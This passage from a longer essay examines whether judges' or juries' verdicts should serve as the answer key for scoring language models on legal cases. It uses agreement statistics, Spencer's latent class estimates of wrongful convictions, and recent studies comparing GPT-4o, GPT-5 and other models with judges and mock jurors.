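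People put the chance that a blue bus did it at about 80% in both versions, but they were much less willing to make the company pay when the only evidence was its share of the traffic. Wells found this reluctance in both students and experienced judges. Later researchers named it the Wells effect, and *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tried to explain it.

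A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, and 80% is well above that threshold. In a hundred accidents like this one, always holding Blue Bus liable would produce 20 wrong decisions, while never doing so would produce 80. Judges and lay people were therefore both wrong if the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible.

However, real courts also refuse to find a company liable on this kind of evidence. An article from Oxford University Press traces the puzzle to a lawsuit that failed. One defence of the refusal is that the company's share of the traffic would have been the same whichever bus hit the dog, whereas a witness's report depends on what happened. Another is that Blue Bus would have to pay for every accident with an unidentified bus, and its rivals for none, however carelessly they drove. These are good reasons for a legal system to require more than a probability,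 but the refusal still leaves the 80 victims uncompensated.

An experimenter who scores people against probability theory will therefore report an error where a lawyer sees a sound decision. A model that answered "liable" simply because the probability was 80% would disagree with both the judges and the lay people.

### Where legal training did help

Judges do seem to resist bias from political loyalty, at least when they interpret the law. Kahan and colleagues (2016) gave two problems about the meaning of a statute to 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. In one problem, participants had to decide whether defendants who left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some read that the defendants were helping people who had crossed the border illegally, and others that they were building a fence to keep such people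 out.

The statute was unclear enough that either answer was defensible. But the answer should not depend on whether one likes the defendants' cause. Members of the public tended to answer in line with their values, and the judges did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. The 217 lawyers resembled the judges. The 284 law students were only a little less partisan than the public, which suggests that a few terms of law school are not enough. (It is also possible that people with the right temperament are more likely to stay in the profession.)

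This is an advantage for judges as a reference standard on questions of legal interpretation. The experiment is weaker evidence about juries, because the members of the public who took part had no fellow jurors to argue with and no judge to explain what the statute meant, as a judge does in a jury trial.

Judges also know what legal standards of proof mean. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports the average and median probability judges and jurors said they would need before deciding against a defendant.

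| | Judges | Jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a reasonable doubt: average | 89% | 79% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt: median | 88% | 86% |
| Civil standard: average | 61% | 77% |
| Civil standard: median | 54% | 75% |

The correct answer for the civil standard is anything just above 50%. More than half of the judges chose 55% or less, compared with 10 of the 69 jurors. MacCoun would let the judges' answer serve as the standard on this kind of narrow legal question.

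The criminal standard has no official number. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* links the usual figure of 90% to the maxim of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the maxim means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, *k* is 10 and the threshold is 91%. Judges gave averages close to that in two surveys decades apart. The average was 90.3% in a survey of federal judges published in 1982, and 90.1% among the 124 judges in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), who answered between 2007 and 2012.

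### More consistent, but not necessarily more correct

In other experiments, judges agreed more with one another than lay people did, but it was unclear whose answers were better. Wissler, Hart and Saks (1999) asked judges, lawyers and lay people to set compensation for injuries. Vidmar reports that the lay people's awards were generally higher and varied more. Lay people tended to see the injuries as more severe, though they described the injuries' characteristics much as the judges did. This fits the finding from the 1950s trials that juries awarded about 20% more than judges would have. But there is no objectively correct award for an injury such as a crushed hand, so the lay people's awards may have been too high or the judges' too low.

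Low variation is valuable because two people with the same injury should get similar sums. But comparing individual judges with individual jurors may understate how consistent juries are. If twelve people made independent estimates and a jury awarded the average, its awards would vary only about 29% as much as those of a single juror (1 divided by the square root of 12). Juries could then be more consistent than judges even if individual jurors varied three times as much as individual judges. Real juries don't simply average their members' estimates, however. When Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had more than 500 mock juries discuss punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, the juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand.

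Simon and Mahan found a similar contrast when they asked about fourteen different crimes. The law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for all of them. The average certainty judges required to convict barely changed, from 87% for petty theft to 92% for murder, while the jurors' median rose from 75% to 95%. The judges were closer to the law as written, but not necessarily wiser, since it is not absurd to want more certainty before convicting someone of murder than of petty theft.

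### The trouble with jurors' stated thresholds

Taken at face value, the averages for the criminal standard imply that jurors will convict on weaker proof than judges. Some later figures are lower still. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites a 1996 experiment in which 480 adults eligible for jury service put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 61%, which would make a wrongful conviction only about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But in real trials juries acquit more often than judges would, and the verdicts that Eisenberg and colleagues analysed suggest that judges have the lower threshold.

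A closer look at the 1971 data removes part of the conflict. The jurors had listened to a forty-minute recording of a murder trial and deliberated about it, while the judges had answered a questionnaire by post without hearing a trial, so the two groups had not considered the same case. In all, 347 judges and 69 jurors gave a figure. Of these, 106 judges (31%) and 25 jurors (36%) answered "ten out of ten", so the jurors were slightly more likely to demand certainty. Writers sometimes wrongly give 106 and 25 as the sizes of the two groups.

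A small group of low answers pulled down the jurors' average. Eleven jurors said that a probability of 50% or less would be enough to convict, compared with one judge. Five of the eleven gave figures below 50%, and the published average can only be right if those five answers averaged roughly 10%. It is hard to believe that anyone would convict a person who was 90% likely to be innocent, so these five may have misread the question, perhaps by stating how much doubt they would tolerate. Without the eleven, the jurors' average is 88%, almost the same as the judges'.

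The survey answers predict that juries will be harsher than judges in criminal trials and less favourable to claimants in civil ones, but real verdicts show neither pattern. A comment published with the study, *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, called the gap on the civil standard an important disagreement, because a claimant who needs to reach 75% is worse off than one who needs only a little over 50%. If jurors applied the numbers they gave, people who sue would do much worse before juries than before judges. In the civil trials of the 1950s, however, juries and judges favoured the injured person about equally often.

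Courts have sometimes relied on these numbers anyway. In 2004 the appeal court in Washington, DC, reversed a robbery finding against a juvenile. The only evidence was the victim's identification, and she had put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan and said that very few judges, if any, would convict at 80%, and none at 70%. The dissenting judge called the effort to put a number on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold." Simon and Mahan's figures don't support the majority's claim, since 31% of their judges put the probability needed to convict at 80% or less, and 8% put it at 70% or less.

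If jurors' thresholds are about the same as judges', the best-supported explanation for juries' greater leniency is deliberation. Bornstein and Greene describe a "leniency effect", in which discussing the reasonable-doubt standard makes juries more likely than individual jurors to favour the defendant. Acquittal is easier to argue for than conviction, because a single reasonable doubt is enough to acquit.

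Simon and Mahan's jurors moved in just this way. Half of them had given a verdict first and a probability afterwards, and in that half the share voting guilty fell from 51% before deliberation to 32% after it. In the other half, who had estimated the probability first, it fell from 38% to 19%. (Thinking in numbers may have made those jurors more cautious from the start, although the groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference.)

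That was a single case, and it divided people almost evenly before they deliberated, so deliberation could easily change the result. According to Bornstein and Greene, the side with the majority at the start of deliberation wins in about 90% of trials. In the 1950s trials, judges deciding alone would have convicted more often than juries did, by 14.7 percentage points. Even if the jury in each of the remaining 10% of trials had started with a majority for conviction and then acquitted, nearly a third of that difference would be unexplained. Some of those juries must have hung or moved towards conviction, so deliberation probably explains much less than two-thirds of the difference.

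Vidmar points out that judges also often have information about a defendant's criminal record that the jury never hears. A judge who knows about three earlier burglaries could find the same testimony more convincing, and so convict more often than the jury while requiring just as much proof. Experiments remove this difference by giving everyone the same file, which would help to explain why lay people don't look especially lenient in them.

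Studies of mock jurors who believed their case was real don't support another possible explanation, that consequences make people cautious. That explanation would reconcile the two kinds of evidence, because only the jury's verdict counted in the American questionnaire studies and nobody's answer counts in a survey about thresholds. The Korean trials don't support it either, because the judges decide who goes to prison there, yet the jury is still usually more lenient.

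Deliberation and judges' extra knowledge together seem a more likely explanation for why judges and juries disagree than any difference in what the two groups mean by reasonable doubt. Deliberation is harder to account for in a reference standard, because surveying individuals is cheaper than assembling juries. In Simon and Mahan's study, a model that answered "guilty" would have agreed with 31 of the 69 jurors before they deliberated, but with only one of the ten juries they formed. Five of the other juries acquitted the defendant and four hung.

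## What an agreement rate says about accuracy and about a model's score

A high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that judges or juries decide correctly, because they can make the same mistakes or agree by chance. Statisticians can learn something about accuracy from agreement, but only with extra assumptions. Their methods also help interpret a language model's score when some verdicts in the answer key are wrong.

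The calculations leave out hung juries, so the agreement rates are 80% for the 1950s trials and 77% for those from 2000–2001.

### Agreement by chance

Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so their verdicts would often match even if neither considered the evidence. The 1950s table, excluding hung juries, shows how often this would happen.

| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
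| Judge would acquit | 14.2% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.9% | 65.6% | 83.5% |
| Total | 32.1% | 67.9% | 100% |

If judges had convicted at random in 83.5% of trials and juries at random in 67.9%, both would have convicted in 0.835 × 0.679 = 56.7% of trials and both would have acquitted in 0.165 × 0.321 = 5.3%. They would therefore have agreed by chance in 62% of trials. Spencer gets the same figure for 2000–2001.

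Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this chance agreement. It divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 1950s trials it is

(0.798 − 0.620) / (1 − 0.620) = 0.47.

For 2000–2001 it is 0.38. Spencer cites a standard statistics textbook by Fleiss that would call both figures fair to poor.

That label is a little harsh. Kappa can reach 1 only if judges and juries convict equally often, and judges would have convicted 15.6 percentage points more often than juries did. That gap alone makes them disagree in at least 15.6% of trials, which limits kappa to 0.59. They disagreed in 20.2%, so most of the disagreement comes from juries convicting less often, and fairly little from judges and juries choosing different defendants to convict.

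Judges and juries agreed less about the evidence than about the verdict. In 2000–2001, their ratings of the evidence as weak, medium or strong matched in 56% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22. They may have disagreed partly because they were comparing the trial with different cases. A judge has seen many other prosecutions, while Spencer doesn't know where jurors get their idea of strong evidence and suggests television as a guess.

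Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. A judge and jury who reached the same verdict in every case would have a kappa of 1, even if they convicted innocent people and acquitted guilty ones.

### From agreement to accuracy

When a judge and jury disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, one of them is wrong. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, uses this fact to set an upper limit on the accuracy of the less accurate group. In the 1950s, judge and jury disagreed in about 20 of every 100 trials, so between them they made at least 20 mistakes. The less accurate group made at least 10 of these, so it was right at most 90% of the time. For 2000–2001 the limit is 88.5%. In general it is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the agreement rate.

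This limit is generous, because it allows for the possibility that judges and juries were never wrong together. Spencer's main estimate is lower. Suppose that judges and juries are equally accurate, each giving the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then right with probability *p*², and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². There are only two possible verdicts, so a judge and jury who are both wrong also agree. The agreement rate is therefore

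*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Multiplying this out gives *r* = 2*p*² − 2*p* + 1, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½ (1 ± √(2*r* − 1)).

The agreement rate in 2000–2001 was 0.769, so 2*r* − 1 is 0.538, its square root is 0.733, and *p* is either 0.87 or 0.13. The 1950s rate of 0.798 gives a *p* of either 0.89 or 0.11.

The equation has two solutions because judges and juries who were each right in 13% of trials would agree as often as if they were each right in 87%. Spencer uses the higher figure and accepts that this overstates accuracy if the lower one is correct. The choice is sensible, since a court that was right in 13% of trials would be right in 87% if it reversed every verdict, but it rests on general confidence in courts and not on the data.

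More raters would not remove this difficulty. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that assess the same items. Agreement among any number of agents shows consensus, not correctness, and comparing them can reveal how each is biased relative to the others but not a bias they all share. Similarly, the 1950s trials show that juries were more lenient than judges, but not whether juries were too lenient, judges were too harsh, or both were too harsh.

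### Why the estimate is probably too high

Spencer's 87% estimate assumes that judges and juries make mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they sit through the same trial. If the witnesses pick out the wrong man, both will probably convict him, and the formula will count much of that agreement as accuracy. So the estimate is probably further off if a "correct" verdict is one that matches what really happened than if it is one that the evidence supported.

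Mistakes also coincide because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that judges and juries are always right in the easy half of cases, and that each is right 70% of the time in the other half. Each then has an overall accuracy of 85%. They agree in all the easy cases and in 58% of the hard ones (0.7² + 0.3²), or 79% overall. For 79% agreement, Spencer's formula gives an accuracy of 88%, which is three points too high even though the judge's and jury's mistakes are independent within any single case.

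The 1950s data show signs of this, since judges and juries agreed in 91% of clear trials but 59% of close ones. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives an accuracy of 95% in clear trials and 72% in close ones, which averages to 85%, compared with 87% when it is applied to all 1,191 trials together. Sorting trials into only two groups must miss a lot of the variation in difficulty, so the full correction would probably be larger.

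Spencer calculated how much such dependence could lower the accuracy estimate for 2000–2001. If it raised the agreement rate by 6.5 percentage points, the accuracy of both groups would be 82%, and if it raised the rate by 13.7 points, accuracy would be 76%. Dependence can also lower the agreement rate, for instance if jurors sense what the judge wants and react against it. The estimate would then be too low, but Spencer thinks this is the exception.

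The formula also assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate. If judges were right 10 percentage points more often than juries, then at the same agreement rate juries would be right about 82% of the time and judges about 92%. Spencer finds it plausible that judges are more accurate on average, because they know the law better and may have information the jury never sees. If juries were more accurate, the 87% would instead be an upper limit for judges.

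The agreement rate implies that the less accurate group was wrong in at least about one trial in eight, unless juries were less likely to be wrong when the judge was wrong. The standard error is under two percentage points, but it does not account for possible errors in the assumptions, which matter more.

### Separating wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals

An overall accuracy of 87% doesn't show how many of the mistakes were convictions of people who were not guilty. To estimate that, researchers use a latent class model, a statistical method for estimating error rates from several imperfect ratings when nobody can observe the truth. They assume that the defendants fall into two hidden groups, the truly guilty and the truly not guilty, and then find the group sizes and error rates that best reproduce the actual verdicts.

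A single table of judges' and juries' verdicts is not enough to work out how accurate either is. There are five unknowns: the share of defendants who are guilty, how often judges convict the not guilty and acquit the guilty, and the same two error rates for juries. The table has four percentages, but only three carry separate information because the four add up to 100. Many different combinations of error rates would therefore fit the table exactly.

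Gastwirth and Sinclair found a way around this in 1998, using 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s data. They assumed that judges had the same error rates for both crimes, and that juries did too, but that the share of guilty defendants differed. The tables of judge and jury verdicts for the two crimes then give six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns (four error rates and two shares of guilty defendants). They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of the guilty and judges only 1%, and that both almost never convicted defendants who were not guilty. Juries would then have been right in 82% of burglary trials and 84% of car theft trials, and judges in about 99% of both.

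These results are weaker than they look as evidence that judges would make an almost perfect answer key. The estimate that judges convicted none of the truly not guilty has a standard error of 40 percentage points. By the model's estimates, only 8% of burglary defendants and 19% of car theft defendants were not guilty, so few trials could show how judges treated them. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. Burglary and car theft cases may rest on different kinds of evidence, and even a moderate difference in error rates would upset the calculation.

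Spencer could drop that assumption for the 2000–2001 trials because judges and jurors had rated the strength of the evidence. He had complete information for 271 trials. Each side had two possible verdicts and three possible ratings, which makes 36 possible patterns. The most common pattern, with 52 trials, was that judge and jury both convicted and both thought the evidence strong. The latent class model splits each pattern into guilty and not guilty defendants. It assumes, roughly, that the judge's verdict doesn't help predict the jury's once the defendant's group and both sides' ratings of the evidence are known.

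Spencer preferred two versions of the model. The simpler one gives these estimates. Standard errors are in percentage points, except in the last two rows, where they are in trials.

| | Judges | Juries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 88% (4) | 83% (3) |
| Truly not guilty defendants convicted | 37% (9) | 25% (7) |
| Truly guilty defendants acquitted | 2% (2) | 14% (3) |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 10.5 (3.7) | 7.1 (2.4) |
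| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 1.3 (1.4) | 9.8 (2.8) |

The model estimates that 28% of the defendants belong in the "not guilty" group. Because the guilty group is much larger, juries wrongly acquit more people than they wrongly convict, even though they convict a quarter of the not guilty and acquit only 14% of the guilty. On these estimates, about 10% of the people juries convicted were not guilty.

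Judges' estimated accuracy is five percentage points higher than juries', but the standard error of that difference is also five points, so it could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that judges and juries make different mistakes. Juries acquit more guilty defendants than judges do, and probably convict fewer who are not guilty.

Judges' higher accuracy also depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad, which the criminal law does not do. Per 100 trials, juries make about 3.4 fewer wrongful convictions than judges and 8.4 more wrongful acquittals. If a wrongful conviction is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal (8.4 divided by 3.4), juries' mistakes do less total harm. Almost any interpretation of "beyond a reasonable doubt" makes a wrongful conviction much worse than that. On this calculation, judges would be the better standard for how often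 a model is right, and juries for how much harm its verdicts would do. However, the difference in wrongful convictions has a standard error of 3.0, so this is a reason to collect more data but not yet to prefer juries.

Juries acquitted an estimated 1.4 guilty people for each innocent person they convicted, while judges convicted about eight innocent people for each guilty person they acquitted. Neither estimate is close to Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted. These ratios depend on who is on trial as well as on how cautious the court is, because a court can convict only as many innocent people as prosecutors bring before it.

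### How far to trust these error rates

The estimate that judges convicted 37% of defendants who were not guilty does not seem to reflect only the juries' leniency. If juries acquit often, a model built on agreement might treat many of the judges' convictions as mistakes. To test this, Spencer gave extra weight to trials in which the jury convicted, until juries convicted slightly more often than judges. The estimate for judges stayed at 37%.

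Other changes made more difference. In five of the 271 trials, the jury convicted despite rating the evidence as weak, possibly because some jurors misread the scale. Leaving out those five trials lowers the estimated share of not guilty defendants whom juries convicted from 25% to 17%. (The paper attributes these figures to judges, but they match its estimates for juries.) The estimate is too sensitive to a few trials to base a policy on.

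The structure of the model also matters. Spencer tried a version in which a defendant's actual guilt or innocence had no direct link to how strong the evidence seemed. Under that version, juries convicted an estimated 6% of not guilty defendants. Another version, which he called cynical, assumed that the truth had no direct influence on verdicts. It implied that 94% of defendants were not guilty and that judges were right only 25% of the time. Both versions fit the 36 patterns clearly worse than the ones he preferred, which is a fair reason to reject them, but the range of answers shows how much the result depends on the statistician's assumptions.

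It is also uncertain what the two hidden groups represent. The model finds them from patterns of verdicts and ratings, and a statistician labels them "guilty" and "not guilty". Judges and juries should both acquit when the proof is weak, so the model will tend to put such defendants in the "not guilty" group. Spencer concludes that the groups probably mix the two senses of a correct verdict, so the 28% may include people who committed the crime but whose guilt the prosecution couldn't prove.

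The trials were not a random sample either. Some courts refused to take part, and nobody recorded what share of trials the study covered in the four that participated. Spencer warned against applying the estimates even to other cases in those four courts, and wrote that they "are no basis for action other than future studies." The standard errors in the table assume random sampling, so the real uncertainty is larger.

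A year later, Spencer (2008) gave a more general warning in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* Under conditions that often hold, a latent class model in effect sorts cases into the two groups that make the raters look as accurate as possible. The true groups will usually differ from these, and the raters' true error rates will then be higher than the model's estimates.

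He gave two examples in which researchers could check the answer. One used data from three hearing tests on 666 people and a reliable diagnosis for each person. The first test wrongly indicated a problem in 40% of people without one, but a latent class model that used only the results of the three tests estimated this rate at 13%. For all three tests, the model underestimated both how often the test wrongly indicated a problem and how often it missed one.

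In the other example, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different ways, and the researchers compared their answers with the registrar's records. When asked whether they had ever received a D or an F, 26% of those who had one on record said no. The latent class model put this figure at 2%. People who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, presumably gave the same answer however the question was worded, so the model classified their consistent answers as true. It would make the same error if a judge and jury both believed a lying witness.

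For juries, then, the estimated error rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Spencer's analysis supports the same conclusion about the estimate of how often judges acquit the guilty. But the 37% estimate for how often judges convict the not guilty could be too high or too low. The mismatch between the hidden groups and the true ones could have inflated it by up to about 18 percentage points.

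### How the answer key can change the ranking of models

The 1950s table also shows how a model's score could depend on whether judges or juries are the standard. We can calculate scores from the table for three hypothetical language models that decide all those trials. The first always answers "guilty". The second, the cautious model, convicts only when both the judge and the jury would. The third, the strict model, convicts when either of them would.

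| | Score against judges | Score against juries | Kappa against judges | Kappa against juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "guilty" | 83.5% | 67.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious model | 82.1% | 97.7% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Strict model | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The model that always answers "guilty" matches the judge in the 83.5% of cases where the judge would convict. The cautious model matches the judge in 82.1% of cases, made up of the 65.6% where judge and jury would both convict and the 16.5% where the judge would acquit. A researcher who used judges as the standard would rank a model that ignores the facts slightly above one that follows them closely. With juries as the standard, the cautious model would score 30 points higher than the other.

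Kappa is zero for the model that always answers "guilty", because all of its agreement is agreement by chance. But kappa can't be used to decide which of the other two models is better. The strict model scores much higher if judges are the standard, and the cautious one scores much higher if juries are. No statistic can resolve this, because both models gave the same verdict as the judge and jury in every trial where those two agreed, and differed from each other only in the trials where judge and jury disagreed.

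It would help to report a model's score separately for convictions and acquittals. When judges are the standard, the model that always answers "guilty" matches every conviction and no acquittals, while the cautious model matches 79% of the convictions and every acquittal. Their overall scores are almost the same, at 83.5% and 82.1%, so a reader who saw only those scores couldn't tell that the first model never acquits and the second is more cautious than the judges.

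A model's score against judges' verdicts and its score against juries' verdicts can differ by no more than the share of cases in which judge and jury disagree, so by at most 20.2 points in the 1950s trials. If a test included only cases where judge and jury disagreed, the scores could differ by up to 100 points, and each would be 100% minus the other.

### Why a perfect model would not get full marks

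A model that always gives the correct verdict will match the reference standard exactly when the reference is right, so its score will equal the reference's accuracy. By Spencer's estimates for 2000–2001, it would score 88% against judges and 83% against juries.

A model can score higher than the reference's own accuracy only by repeating some of the reference's mistakes. The cautious model scored 97.7% against the juries of the 1950s. If those juries were right in 89% of trials, the highest figure Spencer's formula suggests, they were wrong in 11%. The model differed from them in only 2.3% of trials, so it must have made the same mistake as the jury in at least 8.7%.

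Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test by comparing it with an established one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* explains that if the established test is imperfect, the comparison can't show that the new one is more accurate. This matters most when the new test is supposed to be a big improvement. Mistakes in the answer key have little effect on a poor language model's score, because most of the answers marked wrong really are wrong, but they may account for most of the marks a very good model loses.

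If researchers know how accurate the reference is, they can sometimes correct the score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for people who check a model's answers and sometimes mark them wrongly. Let *s* be the chance that they mark a correct answer as correct, *a* the chance that they mark a wrong answer as correct, and *t* the model's true accuracy. The share of answers they mark as correct is then

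*s* × *t* + *a* × (1 − *t*).

If a jury's verdict is the answer key and the jury is right 83% of the time, *s* is 0.83. A wrong answer gets credit whenever the jury was also wrong, so *a* is 0.17. (This ignores the difference between the two kinds of mistake.) A model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.764, or about 76%. Subtracting *a* from the score and dividing by *s* − *a* recovers the model's accuracy, which here is (0.764 − 0.17) / 0.66 = 0.90.

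The correction works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the jury's. A model that copied the jury every time would score 100%, and the formula would put its true accuracy at 126%. A researcher could tell from this impossible result that the mistakes are shared. But a model that repeated only some of the jury's mistakes could get a corrected score of, say, 95%, which would be too high but believable.

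Mistakes that a model shares with judges can also make it appear far better than an equally accurate model. Suppose two models are each right in 90% of cases, and the judges are right in 88%. If the first model's mistakes are independent of the judges', it agrees with them in 80.4% of cases (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12). If the second model is wrong only when the judges are, it agrees with them in 98% of cases (88% where both are right and 10% where both are wrong).

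*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found, in simulated medical tests, that an imperfect reference strongly biased the measured difference in accuracy between two tests only if one test's errors were closely related to the reference's errors and the other's were not. The same could easily happen when comparing language models. A model that learned from many judges' written decisions might pick up the judges' mistakes along with the law, and would then score higher than its accuracy deserved when judges are the standard. A model that learned mostly from ordinary people's opinions might have the same advantage when juries are the standard.

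### Adding a third rater

A researcher can treat both judges and juries as fallible and estimate their error rates by adding a third verdict on each trial. Spencer suggests getting it from a retired judge who watches the trial. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies supply seven separate numbers. That is enough to estimate the seven unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the share of guilty defendants) without grouping trials by crime or using ratings of the evidence. The method still assumes that the three raters make their mistakes independently.

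The independence assumption is rarely quite true, but making it may do less damage than trusting one rater completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates. The estimates were still much better than those from treating an imperfect test as the gold standard.

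A language model could be the third rater, and would cost much less than a retired judge. The researcher would then estimate the model's error rates alongside those of the judges and juries, without treating anyone's verdicts as the correct answers. Independence is again the difficulty, since a retired judge shares the sitting judge's training, and a model may have learned from what both of them wrote. Shadow jurors, like those in the South Korean study, would be less likely to share the judge's mistakes but more likely to share the jury's.

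Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between one model's repeated ratings of the same text. Ten ratings with correlation *c* carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9*c*) independent ratings, which here is between 1.07 and 1.81. A latent class model that treated the ten ratings as separate opinions gave biased estimates and overstated their precision. Ten verdicts from one model on Leroy Reed would be much closer to one juror's vote than to the votes of a whole jury.

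## Language models compared with judges and with lay people

Since the start of 2025, several teams have given language models legal cases or questions that people had also decided. Some compared the models with federal judges or law students, and others with mock jurors or members of the public. The models followed the law more rigidly than judges did, convicted less readily than mock jurors, and usually varied less than either. Each finding can count for or against a model, depending on whose decisions are the standard.

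### Following the law more closely than judges do

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had already decided. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the judges' results in 2016. The appeal came from a real case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

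Precedent strongly affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Sympathy for a defendant influenced them here, although political loyalties had not influenced judges in Kahan's experiment with two unclear statutes.

Only 15 or 16 of the 31 judges read about each kind of defendant or each kind of precedent. With groups that small, chance could plausibly explain a difference in their decisions of less than roughly 35 percentage points. So the judges may have given precedent some weight that the experiment was too small to detect.

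Posner and Saran criticize GPT-4o as a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rules and considers nothing else. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that the human judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

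That last argument overlooks the possibility that experienced judges, though surely better than students at most of the job, could still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. The experiment doesn't show whether the judges were avoiding an unjust result or simply liked the defendant. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the result as showing "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

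The judges look less wise in the follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, in which Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Some versions of the case supplied a rule, which decides the question by a fact such as where the accident happened. Others supplied a standard, which calls for judgment, such as about which state has the closest connection to the dispute. The location of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were also varied.

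GPT-5 reportedly chose the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance if they had two states' laws to choose from. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of their departures from the law may have been deliberate. But according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors, which are hard to see as wise.

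The two experiments give very different pictures of the models under different reference standards:

| Experiment | Reference standard | How the model does |
|---|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal (GPT-4o) | Precedent | Well |
| War-crimes appeal (GPT-4o) | Law students | Well |
| War-crimes appeal (GPT-4o) | Federal judges | Badly |
| Car accident (GPT-5) | The law, as the researchers read it | 100% |
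| Car accident (GPT-5) | Federal judges | 52% |

The figure in the last row follows from the others, because a model that is always right gets a score equal to the accuracy of its reference standard.

Posner argues that the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law. Judges use legal rules to justify their decisions in written opinions, and a judge swayed by sympathy is unlikely to say so in print. A model trained on those opinions would learn the reasons judges give, which leave out some of the reasons they act on, so it is doubtful that training on more opinions would bring the model closer to judges' actual decisions.

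A model's decisions also depend on its instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the individual case. People weighed law and justice against each other. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just.

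A researcher who asks a model for its "legal judgment" and one who asks for its "moral judgment" may get largely unrelated answers, even though a human judge or juror would mix the two. Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalistic by telling them to consider sympathy for the parties, or by asking them to predict what judges would decide rather than decide the case themselves, but the models remained far more rigid than people. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Posner and Saran had also tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge.

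### Distance from the average judge

Judges can usually choose from a wide range of sentences, so there is no single legally correct answer to check a model against. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), by Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same offenders, sometimes with worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they measured how far each answer was from the judges' average.

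All the models came closer to that average than the judges typically did. The researchers conclude that a properly prompted model can sentence more accurately than human judges.

But this measure favours any model that gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose five judges sentence the same offender to 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 years. Their average is 6 years, and they are on average 2 years away from it. A model that always gives 7½ years is only 1½ years away, so it scores better than the judges, although it is harsher than three of the five and never gives the 6 years that the measure treats as correct.

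The general formula shows why. Let *b* be the model's bias, meaning the gap between its average sentence and the judges' average. Let *v* and *σ* be the standard deviations of the model's sentences and the judges' sentences. The model's average squared distance from the judges' mean is *b*² + *v*², while the judges' is *σ*², because they have no bias relative to their own mean. A model whose sentences barely vary is therefore closer to the mean on this measure as long as its bias is smaller than *σ*, so it can be more biased and still come out closer when the judges disagree more.
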